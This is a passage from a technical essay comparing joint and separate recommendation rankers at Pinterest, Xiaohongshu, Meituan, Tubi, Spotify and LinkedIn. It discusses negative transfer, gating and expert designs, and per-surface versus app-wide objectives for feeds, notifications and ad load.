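Pinterest has also merged the models used in one stage of its ads funnel. In this stage, a light ranker narrows down a very large number of ads between retrieval and the heavy rankers. *MTMD* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the single model that replaced nine production models on the Home Feed, Search and Related Pins.

MTMD is a two-tower network with some parts that serve only one surface. The user's tower has a component for each of the three surfaces, and the ad's tower has one for standard ads and one for shopping ads. Each component combines layers that specialize in one prediction, such as a click, with layers meant to learn what different surfaces and kinds of ads have in common. A small network sets the weight of each group of layers. To select ads for the search page, the user's tower runs only its search component.

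Much like the early ranker on Instagram's Explore, the model learns from the heavy rankers' predictions rather than directly from clicks. It therefore depends on heavy rankers that were not part of the merger.

In the live test, MTMD raised the click rate on ads by 2.41% and lowered the price of a click by 1.96%. Pinterest gave both groups the same advertising budget, so advertisers got more clicks for the same money. On the Home Feed, the click rate rose by 3.62%. The results for Search and Related Pins are identical on all six measures, probably because of a copying error, so we can't tell which surface gained more.

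Offline, MTMD reduced click-prediction errors by 20% to 36% on the Home Feed and Related Pins, but only by 12% to 17% on Search. Perhaps data from other surfaces adds less on Search because the query is already such a strong sign of what someone wants. However, each of the old models had a simpler design and was trained on only one combination of surface and ad type, so these figures reflect both pooled data and a better design.

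A later experiment shows how a change to a merged model can affect its surfaces differently. A long click is one after which the user stays on the ad for more than 30 seconds, so nobody can make a long click without clicking first. Yang and colleagues built this into the model:

P(long click) = P(click) × P(long click, given a click)

Pinterest also gave click prediction more weight in training. The click rate rose by 0.61% on the Home Feed and by 0.43% on Related Pins, where people also hid 6.15% fewer ads. On Search, the click rate fell by 0.18% and people hid 4.37% more ads. Some of these differences may be noise, but with separate models Pinterest could have made the change on two surfaces and left Search alone. The result resembles negative transfer, in which training two tasks together makes a model less accurate on one of them, but here the trigger was a change to a model the surfaces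 already shared.

Pinterest has since replaced MTMD, according to thenote.app's *GPU-Serving Two-Tower Models for Lightweight Ads Engagement Prediction*, a short summary of a Pinterest engineering post. The new model reduced the error in click prediction by 5% to 10%. Separating standard ads from shopping ads improved accuracy further and let engineers develop the model faster. The summary doesn't make clear whether Pinterest now trains two models or one model with more separate parts.

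### Separate rankers with a partly common goal

The final rankers are the hardest part to merge. Li and colleagues write that UniPinRec does not yet replace these rankers because they are tied to other systems, including those that calibrate scores and record training data. Extending UniPinRec to Search and ads is a next step.

Meanwhile, the separate rankers share more and more of their inputs. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding of a Pin's image and text. Pinterest added it to the rankers for the Home Feed, Related Pins, Search and ads, which gives them a shared description of the items but not of the user. The embedding helped most with new material, raising saves of new Pins by about 15% on Related Pins and Search, and clicks on new ads by 8.67%.

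They also share part of their goal. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest trains the rankers for the Home Feed, Related Pins, Search and notifications to value what users do later. For each recommendation, the training system looks up the same user's later actions that day on every surface and adds up a reward:

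reward = v₁ + γv₂ + γ²v₃ + …

Here v₁ is the value of the user's next action, v₂ is the value of the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later actions count less. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values. Suppose a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.5. A user opens a tent photo in the Home Feed, looks at two related Pins without saving them, and saves a third. The save is the third action after the tent photo, so it adds 0.25 to the Home Feed's reward, even though it happened in Related Pins.

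Pinterest adds a prediction head for this reward to each ranker, and the value formula combines the head's output with the predicted likes, saves and clicks. As at Meta, an automatic search outside the model sets the formula's weights. Pinterest looks for weights that keep immediate engagement steady while making people return more often.

Wang and colleagues tested the reward on one surface at a time, against a ranker that predicted only immediate actions. On the Home Feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% across Pinterest and total time in the app by 0.10%. Adding the reward to the Related Pins ranker raised the number of such sessions by 0.15%, and adding it to the notifications ranker raised it by 0.14%. On Search, the share of searches that led to a significant action rose by 0.25%.

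Every ranking team at Pinterest can calculate rewards from a shared table of each user's actions across the app. This let Pinterest credit the Home Feed for saves made in Related Pins without merging its final rankers, though a shared backbone might predict these rewards more accurately.

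## Does training on all surfaces together beat training on each alone?

Training on all surfaces together usually helps the smaller ones, while the largest gains little or nothing. The clearest test comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social app also known as RedNote. Training one model on its feed, ads and shopping recommendations together improved predictions for ads and shopping but not for the feed. Joint training can make results on a surface worse, though, and most live tests have compared a new joint model with an older system, not with separate models of the same design.

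Felfel and Missault (2024) tested a merged ranker on Amazon's customers in *Deep Domain Specialisation for single-model multi-domain learning to rank*. They write that teams often keep separate models for different stores or languages because the teams believe a model does best when it learns only from its own domain, as long as it has enough data there.

### How surfaces can interfere with each other

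Negative transfer, where joint training makes a model worse at one task, happens because shared weights have to suit every surface. Suppose one weight controls how much a film's similarity to what the user watched before affects its ranking. The best value is 0.8 for the home feed and 0.2 for search, where the query matters more. If the error grows with the square of the distance from the best value, training on equal numbers of examples from both surfaces gives a weight of 0.5. If the feed supplies 85% of the examples, the weight becomes 0.71, which is close to the best value for the feed but far too high for search.

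Pooling examples also has a benefit, because each weight becomes less noisy. In a simplified case, the expected squared error of one weight is:

trained alone: v / n

trained together: v / N + d²

Here n is the number of examples from this surface, N is the number from all surfaces, v measures how noisy a single example is, and d is the distance between the best weight for this surface and the best weight for the pooled data. Pooling cuts the noise term by 90% for a surface with a tenth of all the examples, but by only 25% for a surface with three quarters of them, which had less noise to begin with. Pooling is also riskier for a small surface, because the pooled data mostly reflects the larger surfaces, so d tends to be larger for the small one.

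Such conflicts are likely between search and recommendation. According to *Unified Generative Search and Recommendation* (2025), search depends more on the meaning of the query and the item than on which items the same people liked, so a joint model faces a trade-off between the two tasks.

Training on several product categories together can make recommendations worse for some of them, which is called negative transfer. In *WeaveRec* (2025), a model trained on several categories was better than a single-category model at recommending sports goods and food, but worse at clothing and especially beauty products. The paper attributes this to conflicting gradients, meaning that reducing the error on one category moves the model's weights in a direction that increases the error on another. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, found that joint training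 on Amazon product categories made an older model, TIGER, 10.6% worse on average at putting the next product in its top ten, but made Kuaishou's own large pretrained model 2.3% better. The larger model may have benefited because it has more room to keep conflicting patterns apart, though pretraining may have helped just as much.

Joint training may help more across surfaces than across product categories, because a feed and a search page in one app often show the same items to the same people, while beauty and sports shoppers choose between different items.

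### Three surfaces together and apart

Xiaohongshu's engineers trained a ranker on the app's feed, ads and merchant recommendations together, and also trained the same design on each surface alone. They report these AUC values for predicting clicks in *OneModel*:

| Surface | Traffic relative to the feed | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1 | 0.7906 | 0.7905 |
| Ads | 0.2 | 0.7682 | 0.7712 |
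| Merchant recommendations | 0.15 | 0.7789 | 0.7819 |

The results fit the simple formula well. If the number of examples is proportional to traffic, joint training gave the ads model nearly seven times as many examples as training alone, and the merchant model nine times as many. The feed model got only about a third more.

The gain for ads extended beyond clicks. The joint model was better at predicting all seven actions the engineers measured on ads, including likes, comments and hides, with gains of 0.0028 to 0.0050.

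The experiment also separates the effect of joint training from that of a better design, which Meta's figures for GEM do not. On ads alone, the new design beat an earlier one, GenRank, by 0.0034, and joint training added another 0.0030. Joint training added nothing for the feed, but a company might still merge the models to have one to maintain instead of three.

### Gates, experts and gradient isolation

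The usual remedy for negative transfer is to let a shared model behave somewhat differently on each surface. OneModel does this with a gate. For each event t from surface s, the model computes:

gₜ = σ(W_g eₛ + b_g)

output = (SiLU(W₁hₜ) ⊙ gₜ) W₂ + b₂

In the first line, eₛ is a learned embedding of the surface, W_g and b_g are learned parameters, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. In the second line, hₜ is the network's current representation of the event. The weights W₁ and the function SiLU turn it into a list of intermediate values, and ⊙ multiplies each value by its own gate. If a value is 2 and its gate is 0.9 for the feed and 0.1 for ads, the result is 1.8 for the feed and 0.2 for ads. All surfaces use the same W₁ and W₂, so they share most of the calculation, but each can scale the intermediate values differently. After training, the average gate was 0.61 for the feed,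 0.58 for merchant recommendations and 0.54 for ads.

OneModel also uses gradient isolation, which early in training keeps the prediction errors of each surface's part of the network from changing the shared backbone. Those parts predict poorly at that stage, so their errors would push the backbone in noisy or conflicting directions. Meanwhile, the backbone can learn by predicting the next item in users' mixed histories.

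Removing the gate lowered the click AUC for ads from 0.7712 to 0.7701, and removing gradient isolation instead lowered it to 0.7696. Both are still above the 0.7682 of the model trained on ads alone, so ads gained from joint training even with one remedy missing. The engineers report these tests only for ads. Tests on the feed would be more interesting, because the feed had the least to gain from the other surfaces and might have got worse without the remedies.

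Another family of remedies uses experts, small networks that run in parallel. *Unified Heterogeneous Feature Interaction via Effective-Rank Scaling for Recommender Systems* (2026) lists several well-known designs. In MMoE, each task mixes the outputs of the same experts in its own proportions. PLE gradually separates what all tasks share from what is specific to each. STAR combines a shared set of weights with an extra set for each domain. Pinterest's merged ads ranker also mixes shared and specialized layers.

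Meituan, a Chinese company whose app covers food delivery, entertainment and healthcare, uses experts to deal with what its engineers call the "seesaw phenomenon", in which one business gains while another loses. The model that Li, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *MBGR*, describe represents an item for business b as:

e_b = g₁E₁(z) + g₂E₂(z) + … + g₈E₈(z)

Here z is the item's embedding joined to a label for the business, E₁ to E₈ are the experts, and g₁ to g₈ are the weights, which the model computes from z. Every business can use every expert, in different proportions.

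MBGR also changes what the model learns to predict. Normally the training target is the user's next event, whichever business it belongs to. If someone orders lunch ten times between two trips to the cinema, nearly all the targets are lunches. MBGR instead sets a separate target for each business at every point in the history, so after each lunch the model also predicts the next trip to the cinema.

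This change helped small businesses most. Without it, the share of correct predictions in the top ten fell from 5.54% to 3.12% for the smallest of four businesses, which has about a tenth of the merchants. For the largest, with 61% of the merchants, it fell from 2.52% to 2.15%. Replacing the experts with a single common predictor also hurt the smallest business more. Li and colleagues did not compare MBGR with a separate model for each business, so although their results show how to improve joint training, we can't tell from them whether it beats separate training.

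Joint training also requires a company to decide how much weight to give each surface. Meituan gave its smallest business a weight of 1.5 and its largest 0.9, partly because it considered the small one more valuable. All four businesses did better with these weights than with equal ones, even the largest.

### Shared training or shared history?

A joint model can benefit from other surfaces by training on their examples and by using the user's past activity there as input. A separate ranker could use the same history, so only the first benefit requires shared weights.

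Xiaohongshu's engineers hid parts of users' past behaviour from the trained joint model to measure how much each part helped its predictions. Hiding ad history worsened ad predictions the most, but hiding feed history also worsened them. Feed predictions hardly changed when the engineers hid ad history. The models trained on one surface probably received only that surface's history, so some of the joint model's gain on ads may have come from having more information about each user.

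The same question arises at Tubi, a streaming service. Salle, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TubiFM*, turned the histories of about 20 million viewers into text-like sequences of watches and searches. They then trained a language model with a billion parameters to rank titles, carousels (rows of titles) or search results, depending on the prompt. They also trained a specialized version for each task, starting from the same language model. This table gives the share of cases in which the viewer's actual choice was in the top eight:

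| Task | Trained for this task | Trained for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 49.8% | 58.2% |
| Carousels | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Search results | 50.6% | 56.7% |

The joint model outperformed the specialized versions on all three tasks, and Salle and colleagues call this their central result. However, they also removed information from the specialized versions' histories. The title ranker's history left out searches and carousels, the carousel ranker's left out searches and titles, and the search ranker's left out watches that began outside search. If a viewer is halfway through a series and types its first two letters, a search ranker without the viewing history has much less information for predicting which series they want.

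The table therefore shows the combined effect of shared training and a fuller history. A fuller history can matter a lot. When Tubi removed only the breaks between viewing sessions and their timestamps, the joint model's score for titles fell from 58.2% to 55.7%. To measure the effect of shared training alone, Tubi would have to give each specialized version the full history.

More history isn't always better. *Cross-Scenario Unified Modeling of User Interests at Billion Scale* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), from another team at Xiaohongshu, introduces RED-Rec, a retrieval model that reads up to 128 past events. With only the ad history, the model's top ten included an ad the user went on to engage with 4.24% of the time. Adding feed and search events raised this to 4.72%, but simply sorting all the events by time lowered it to 2.10%, about half the ad-only figure.

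The likely reason is that people do far more in the feed than on ads, so feed events take up most of the 128 places. RED-Rec avoids this by reserving some places for each surface and then sorting the chosen events by time.

When Xu and colleagues added the feed history, two of the five older models got worse at putting the right ad in the top ten, although they write that signals from other surfaces consistently improved every model they compared. One of the two, HLLM, fell from 4.21% to 3.68%, but it improved slightly when the list was a thousand items long.

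### When search helps recommendation

Whether joint training on two surfaces helps depends partly on whether the same items are related on both. Penha, Vardasbi and colleagues (2024) tested this at Spotify in *Bridging Search and Recommendation in Generative Retrieval*. They trained a small language model only to recommend, only to search, or to do both, using data on films, playlists and podcasts. They measured recall, the share of the right items that appeared in the model's top 30.

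Joint training improved five of the six results, and the average change across all six was a 16% gain. Podcasts improved most, by 33% for both search and recommendation. The exception was recommending songs for playlists, where recall fell by 18%. In that task, recall rose for the most popular 1% of songs but fell by half for the rest.

Penha and colleagues then used simulated data to find out when training on search and recommendation together helps. If two books both answer the query "medieval setting", training on search moves their embeddings closer together. This helps the model recommend one to readers of the other if the same people like both.

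In the simulation, the model trained only to recommend had a top-ten recall of 90.7%. Joint training raised recall to 98.5% when items that people liked together also shared all their search queries, but lowered it to 84.2% when those items shared none.

Joint training helped search less reliably. The search model trained alone reached 58% recall. Adding recommendation data raised this to 64% when every pair of items that people liked together also answered a common query, but lowered it to 46% when only three quarters of the pairs did. With a smaller sample of the data, adding recommendations raised recall from 32% to 40% even when only three quarters of the pairs matched. As in the simple formula, pooling helps more when a surface has few examples of its own.

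Joint training may also correct the model's estimate of how popular each item is. In another simulation, this worked best when the same items were popular in search and recommendations. But this effect does not seem to explain why joint training did worse on playlists. Of the three real datasets, playlists had the most similar popularity in search and recommendations, and podcasts, which gained most, had the least similar.

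These gains also started from a low level. On podcast recommendations, joint training raised recall from 0.112 to 0.149, while the best conventional recommender in the study reached 0.280. Spotify's later paper, *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger language model, trained on a catalogue of more than 10 million items. It beat strong specialized models in offline tests, and training on one task improved results on others.

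### What the live tests compare

Live tests of joint models have mostly gone well, but they compared the models with the companies' existing systems. *MTFM* (Song, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second joint model that Meituan tested on two parts of its food delivery service. The table lists the main live results for the joint rankers and for MBGR, whose embeddings Meituan fed into its existing ads system.

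| Company and model | Surface | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu, OneModel | Feed | Time spent +0.33%, engagement +1.25% |
| Xiaohongshu, OneModel | Ads | Click-through rate +8.18%, impressions −1.07% |
| Xiaohongshu, OneModel | Merchant recommendations | Direct sales +1.19%, impressions −0.95% |
| Tubi, TubiFM | Search | Viewing time +3.9% |
| Tubi, TubiFM | Carousels | Viewing time +0.30% |
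| Tubi, TubiFM | Titles | Viewing time +0.14%, not significant |
| Meituan, MBGR | Ads for four businesses | Purchases per impression +3.0% to +7.5% |
| Meituan, MTFM | Coupon packages | Orders +2.98% |
| Meituan, MTFM | Food recommendations | Orders +1.45% |

At Xiaohongshu, total ad clicks rose by about 7% with OneModel, even though people saw slightly fewer ads. But the older ranker it replaced had a different design and about a quarter fewer dense parameters, so the test measures the combined effect of the new design and joint training. The extra time people spent in the feed is probably due mostly to the design, because joint training did not improve click predictions there in offline tests.

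Joint training helped most on titles in Tubi's offline tests, but in the live test for titles, TubiFM only matched the old system, which combined more than a dozen retrieval methods with a separate ranker. Offline gains may not carry over to live use. Tubi adopted TubiFM for search and carousels but not for titles. TubiFM cut 99th-percentile latency from 500 to 200 milliseconds on all three surfaces. Search gained most on long and unusual queries, where viewing time rose by 20%. The old search system already used each viewer's full watch history, so access to that history can't explain the gain, but a better model could, even without joint training.

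MTFM's offline results again suggest that the largest surface gains least. Song and colleagues compared MTFM with MTGR, an earlier and fairly similar Meituan model that learns from one surface at a time. Click AUC, calculated separately for each user and then averaged, rose by 0.0076 for food recommendations and 0.0030 for coupon packages, but by only 0.0003 for the homepage, which has the most traffic.

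RED-Rec's live test is the hardest to interpret as evidence for training on all surfaces together. Xiaohongshu added the model to its existing ad retrieval systems as one more source of candidates, and the total value of its advertising rose by 0.89%, but a good new source trained only on ads might have raised it too.

### Results that companies may not publish

Most of these engineers were evaluating joint models they had built themselves. A company that tried joint training, found that its feed got worse and went back to separate rankers would have less reason to publish. Papers about successful models can also leave out some surfaces. Song and colleagues report live results for two surfaces but none for the homepage, where the offline gain was smallest, though Meituan may not have tested the model there yet. Tubi, to its credit, published its neutral result.

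Reports of harm from joint training may be biased as well. Engineers who propose a fix for negative transfer have a reason to show that other methods suffer from it. *WeaveRec*, the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* and *MTFM* all report that an older kind of joint training made some results worse and that their own method fixed the problem. The older methods might have done better with more careful tuning. The Spotify study is less exposed to either bias because it was designed to find out when sharing helps, and it reports both the gains and the loss on playlists.

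*OneTrans-V2* (2026) makes a stricter comparison for the stages of a recommendation funnel. It keeps the architecture, number of parameters, data and training goal the same, and finds that retrieval, early ranking and final ranking all improve when trained together. Xiaohongshu could readily make the same comparison for surfaces in a live test, because it already has a joint model and three separate models of the same design, but it would first have to give the separate models the full history.

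## Does one model mean one objective?

A shared model can still optimize for a different goal on each surface. Separate rankers can also optimize for one goal across the whole app, and Pinterest and LinkedIn were choosing notifications for their effect on visits to the whole service years before either company had a foundation model.

Shared weights and shared data can improve a recommender's predictions, but its choices also depend on which predicted outcomes count and how much.

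### Per-surface and total objectives

A per-surface objective counts only what happens on the surface where the system makes the choice. For surface s:

J_s = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(s, t)]

Here r(s, t) is the reward on surface s at time t, such as minutes of viewing. As in Pinterest's reward for later actions, γ makes later rewards count less, and E is the average over everything the user might do. A total objective adds up the rewards on all surfaces:

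J = E[Σₛ Σₜ γᵗ r(s, t)]

The total is the sum of the per-surface objectives J_s, but rankers that each maximize their own J_s will not generally maximize the sum. If a post in the feed leads a user to spend 20 minutes in search, those minutes add nothing to the feed's objective, so a post that keeps the user in the feed for two more minutes scores higher on that objective.

Suppose an app can send one of two notifications:

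| Notification | Probability that the user opens it | Minutes in the app after opening | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.06 | 10 | 0.6 |

A system that maximizes opens sends A, and one that maximizes total time sends B. The same predictor can supply every number in the table, so the company can switch from A to B without changing the predictor's weights. The predictor could be a shared backbone or a small model that only handles notifications, as long as its training data records how long people stayed.

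A value formula can also combine the two goals, with a weight w₁ on opens and w₂ on minutes. Then A wins only if w₁ is more than ten times w₂, meaning the company values one open more than ten minutes of use.

The table leaves out what the user would have done without a notification. Suppose B announces a new episode that the user would probably have watched tonight anyway, so only 0.1 of its 0.6 expected minutes are extra. A is then the better choice if all of its 0.2 minutes are extra. A total objective therefore has to compare the user's whole time in the app with and without the notification.

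Companies already combine models and objectives in several ways. Pinterest's PinRec can target saves or clicks with the same weights. Four separate Pinterest rankers are credited for what users do later on other surfaces. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest also trained its Related Pins ranker to favor Pins that people return to, using labels for whether they came back. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

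### From counting clicks to counting visits

Kuaishou's *TIM* (2024) shows a per-surface objective in practice. Each user has a daily quota of notifications, and the system spreads them over the day to get the most clicks:

maximize Σᵢ pᵢnᵢ − λ Σᵢ nᵢ², with Σᵢ nᵢ = q

Here pᵢ is the predicted click rate in time slot i, nᵢ is the number of notifications sent then, q is the quota, and λ sets the penalty for sending them all at once. Suppose the click rates are 12% in the evening, 8% at lunchtime and 4% in the morning, the quota is three and λ is 0.02. The best plan is two in the evening, one at lunchtime and none in the morning. This method plans a whole day ahead, but a click that leads to an hour of viewing counts the same as one that leads to none.

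Pinterest also began with clicks. Zhao, in *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, describes a system from early 2016 that set how many days had to pass before a user could get the same type of email again. The more often someone clicked on that type, the shorter the wait. Its successor, which Pinterest published in 2018, gives each user a weekly budget of notifications and aims at visits. The simplest version scored a notification like this:

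utility = (1 − P(visit without it)) × P(click)

A devoted user who has a 95% chance of visiting anyway and clicks on 30% of notifications scores 0.015. A casual user with a 40% chance of visiting anyway and a 10% click rate scores 0.06, and a lapsed user with 2% and 1% scores about 0.01. In Pinterest's data, the highest scores went to people who were active on 4 to 15 of the past 28 days.

This formula treats notifications and ordinary visits as independent and ignores that a second notification in a week adds less than the first. Pinterest therefore trained a model to predict the reward, such as days of activity, for each possible number of notifications. If a user would be active on 2.0 days with one notification, 2.3 with two and 2.4 with three, the third adds only 0.1 days, so Pinterest can send it to someone for whom it adds more. With this system, Pinterest sent about 5% fewer push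 notifications, their click rate rose by 17%, and the number of daily users rose by around 2%. A visit to any surface makes someone a daily user, so this reward already covers the whole app.

LinkedIn estimated the effect of each notification separately. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, describe a model from 2019 that calculates:

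effect = P(visit if sent) − P(visit if not sent)

LinkedIn applied survival analysis, a method from medical research, to badges, the small numbers on an app's icon. Users can't see what a badge is about without opening the app, so it is hard to tell which visits it caused. LinkedIn also often sent another notification before the user had responded to the last one. Survival analysis can learn from these cases because it uses the fact that the user had not visited by the time the next notification was sent. When predicting visits within 24 hours, the model had an AUC of about 0.85, against 0.73 for a simpler model with the same inputs.

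LinkedIn then divided the effect by the probability of a visit without the notification, and sent the notification if the result was above a threshold. If a badge raises one user's probability of visiting from 0.60 to 0.66 and another's from 0.05 to 0.09, the results are 0.1 and 0.8, so the occasional visitor is more likely to get the badge, although the absolute gain is smaller.

In a week-long test, LinkedIn changed only when it sent notifications. Visits rose by 1.86% compared with sending notifications immediately, and visits in which people were active in the feed rose by 1.78%. The timing decision therefore produced most of its value on surfaces other than notifications, and LinkedIn's objective included that value without a shared model.

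Instagram similarly began choosing notifications by how much activity each would add, instead of by predicted click rate. According to Meta (2022), this let the company send substantially fewer notifications without any decline in engagement.

### Reinforcement learning at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's 2019 rule accounted for only the next four hours. Its threshold had to compensate for all later effects, including notification fatigue, and engineers needed one to three weeks of live tests to tune it. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) replaced the rule with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose the actions that lead to the largest total reward over time. The reward was 1 whenever the user visited before the next decision, and the model estimated the discounted sum of future visits if it sent a notification and if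 it waited.

Suppose sending a notification now raises the probability of a visit in the next few hours by 0.05, but fatigue lowers the probability of a visit by 0.01 in each of the ten periods after that. If later visits count as much as immediate ones (γ = 1), sending reduces expected visits by 0.05. If γ is 0.5, the discounted later losses total about 0.01, so sending increases the discounted total by about 0.04. Whether the system sends the notification therefore depends on the γ the engineers choose, even though the predictions are the same.

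To avoid annoying people with a half-trained system, LinkedIn trained the model on a week of recorded decisions, some of them deliberately random, from a small share of users. In a simulation, only 38 of 128 systems trained this way beat the one that had produced the data. The version LinkedIn chose for its live test raised visits by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications, and people unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. The test ran for a week, so it couldn't show whether the gains would last.

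Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to urgent notifications and combined three goals:

reward = w₁ × visits + w₂ × clicks − w₃ × notifications sent

When the engineers raised w₁, the system sent more notifications to win more visits. In a live test, Prabhakar and colleagues found that visits rose by 0.24% and weekly users by 0.18%, while notifications fell by 1.73%. A version with the same goals, but without a safeguard that stops the model from overestimating the value of actions that are rare in its training data, sent 7.72% more notifications and lost 0.69% of weekly users. A total objective is hard to optimize because the model has to learn the distant effects of each choice from noisy data.

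### Newer notification systems

LinkedIn's next system takes the desired results as an input, much as PinRec does. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on sequences of situations, decisions and the rewards that followed. A separate ranker picks the best notification, and the transformer decides whether to send it as a push notification, show it as a badge or hold it back.

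The transformer also learns what range of later clicks and visits is realistic in each situation. Engineers can then request, for example, a result at the 70th percentile of that range. When they requested a higher percentile for clicks, the click rate rose in live tests without retraining.

Compared with the earlier reinforcement learning system, the new one increased visits by 0.72% and reduced the number of notifications by 1.68%. Both systems had similar kinds of reward, but the new one could use more than ten times as many input features. The gain therefore probably came from a better model rather than a broader objective.

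*HGenPush* (2026) describes a Kuaishou model that learns from what people do after they open a notification. People played videos from notifications for 0.43% longer and shared them 7.57% more often than they did with a version trained only on clicks. Kuaishou also judges the system by daily users and total time in the app.

Another Kuaishou model, *KLAN* (2025), chooses which page a user sees on opening the app. Separate objectives for each surface can't settle this choice, because each page would get more use if the app opened on it. Kuaishou judges KLAN by measures such as total time in the app, daily users and retention.

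The effect of a single choice on the whole app is hard to measure. *Large-Scale Notification Dispatch with Bundle Treatments and Multi-Outcome Uplift Optimization*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that one notification changes a user's activity only slightly, which makes the change difficult to separate from chance. A large shared model might help because it could learn from many more examples of what people do after each kind of event.

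### Trading ads against organic content

Every ad takes up space that an organic post could have filled. Raising ad load, the amount of advertising among organic content, brings in more money per minute of use, but people may leave sooner or come back less often. In July 2026 Meta told investors that it was adjusting ad load and improving its systems for choosing when and where each ad appears. It showed 14% more ads in the second quarter than a year earlier because of more users, more engagement and changes in ad load. The average price per ad rose by 12%, and together these increases account for the 27% growth in ad revenue.

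An auction finds the best ad for a slot, but something else has to decide whether the slot should hold an ad at all. Platforms can do this by blending, which means scoring ads and organic items on a common scale. Slides from Pinterest (2022) state the goal like this:

maximize user utility, subject to creator utility ≥ θ₁, merchant utility ≥ θ₂ and ad utility ≥ θ₃

In the simplest case, a system can meet such minimums by multiplying each kind of utility by a weight and adding the results. Pinterest tunes these weights to get the balance it wants, though its real formula is more complicated than a sum. Suppose an organic Pin is worth 0.10 to the user, and an ad is worth 0.04 to the user and 3 cents to Pinterest. If each cent has a weight of 0.01, the ad scores 0.07 and ranks below the Pin. With a weight of 0.03, it scores 0.13 and ranks above it. If Pinterest raises the minimum for ads, the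 weight has to rise too, and more ads replace organic Pins.

Pinterest also estimates an ad's value to the user from predictions. According to a talk published by InfoQ, its ad models predict hides, saves and "good clicks" as well as ordinary clicks, because a system that only maximized clicks might promote spam.

Auctions can also divide users' attention among a company's own products. *Fair Notification Optimization* (2023) reports that some types of Instagram notification compete in an auction. In a live test, the auction did better than the earlier system of decentralized optimization.

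A model trained on both ads and organic content, like the one Meta plans, could make the trade-off more precise. It could learn how an ad affects what someone does with the next ten posts, as well as predict what they will do with each ad and post. For example, it might learn that a second ad late at night makes a certain user close the app, but the same ad at lunchtime doesn't. The system could then show that ad at lunchtime.

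The value formula determines whether people would see more or fewer ads. The model can predict that an ad will earn 3 cents and reduce use by half a minute, but the company has to decide how much that half minute is worth. Separate models could make much of the same improvement if engineers added a label for leaving the app to the ads ranker's training data. A joint model's advantage would be that it already has the full sequence of events.

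### Who chooses the goal

Like Meta's engineers, Prabhakar and colleagues at LinkedIn did more than pick the weights by hand. They started with weights based on past experiments and on analyses of how each metric relates to the company's long-term aims, then trained several versions with different weights and picked the best.

Pinterest also used data to decide which actions to reward. Wang and colleagues looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks, and the researchers used a model to find behaviour that preceded this change. People who saved Pins or followed chains of related Pins were more likely to become regular users, while those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, once the analysis allowed for how much each person had viewed. These are correlations,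 so rewarding saves won't necessarily turn an occasional visitor into a regular one.

Changing the objective has become much easier at Pinterest. Testing a new reward used to take about three weeks, because engineers had to recalculate a large table of labels. They can now calculate the labels during training, so a test takes about two days to set up.

One of these tests shows how a per-surface objective can mislead a team. Pinterest lowered the scores of Pins that people were likely to open and then close within a second. The Home Feed's metrics improved, so a team that looked only at that surface might have kept the change, but activity on other surfaces fell and less regular users came back less often. The engineers then shortened the limit to half a second for those users and adjusted the weights. In a month-long test of the new version, time on the Home Feed rose by 0.2%, time on Related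 Pins by 0.5% and total time by 0.35%.

### How launch decisions favour company-wide metrics

Even a ranker trained only on its own surface's clicks can end up serving a total objective across surfaces, because of how companies decide which changes to keep. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A team may judge each change by an "overall evaluation criterion", a single metric of success. Typically, the team must use a week-long test to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months later.

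Suppose a feed team trains 20 rankers to predict likes and launches the one that most increases daily visits to the app. The team has selected that ranker for its effect on visits, even though none of the 20 was trained to predict them. If the company makes many such choices every year, its separate rankers can gradually become optimized for the same company-wide metric.

This selection is much cruder than training on a total reward, because a launch decision accepts or rejects a whole ranker. A ranker trained on later visits can choose the post that suits each user at each moment. The people deciding on a launch also weigh drawbacks and benefits that the metrics miss.

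Short tests usually favour the same version as longer ones. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But short tests can underestimate the size of an effect. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year.

Sigerson and colleagues also list cases in which a test's result reversed over time. When Facebook began sending only its more relevant notifications, people at first spent less time in the app, but after a year they spent more than the control group. Another Facebook test removed some of the ranking penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. Activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Short tests would have led to the wrong decision in both cases, even with a metric that covered every surface.

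Teams can also learn to raise the short-term metric without improving the long-term one. For example, if people who were active on day 7 of past experiments also tended to be active on day 60, a team might use day-7 activity to predict day-60 activity. But the team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and it then no longer predicts day-60 activity well.

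## Is a shared model a more general optimizer of attention?

A shared model is more general than separate rankers in the sense that it predicts behaviour on more surfaces. Whether it also optimizes for attention across the whole app depends on which outcomes the company counts and how long the company waits for them, and merging the rankers doesn't by itself change either. Merging could still affect this, because a shared model can learn links between surfaces that separate rankers miss, and because the company tests the model's effects on all surfaces together.

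A general optimizer of attention here means a system that chooses items on many surfaces and whose training or testing favours choices for their combined effect on total attention. That effect includes how choices on one surface change attention on another.

### Three kinds of generality

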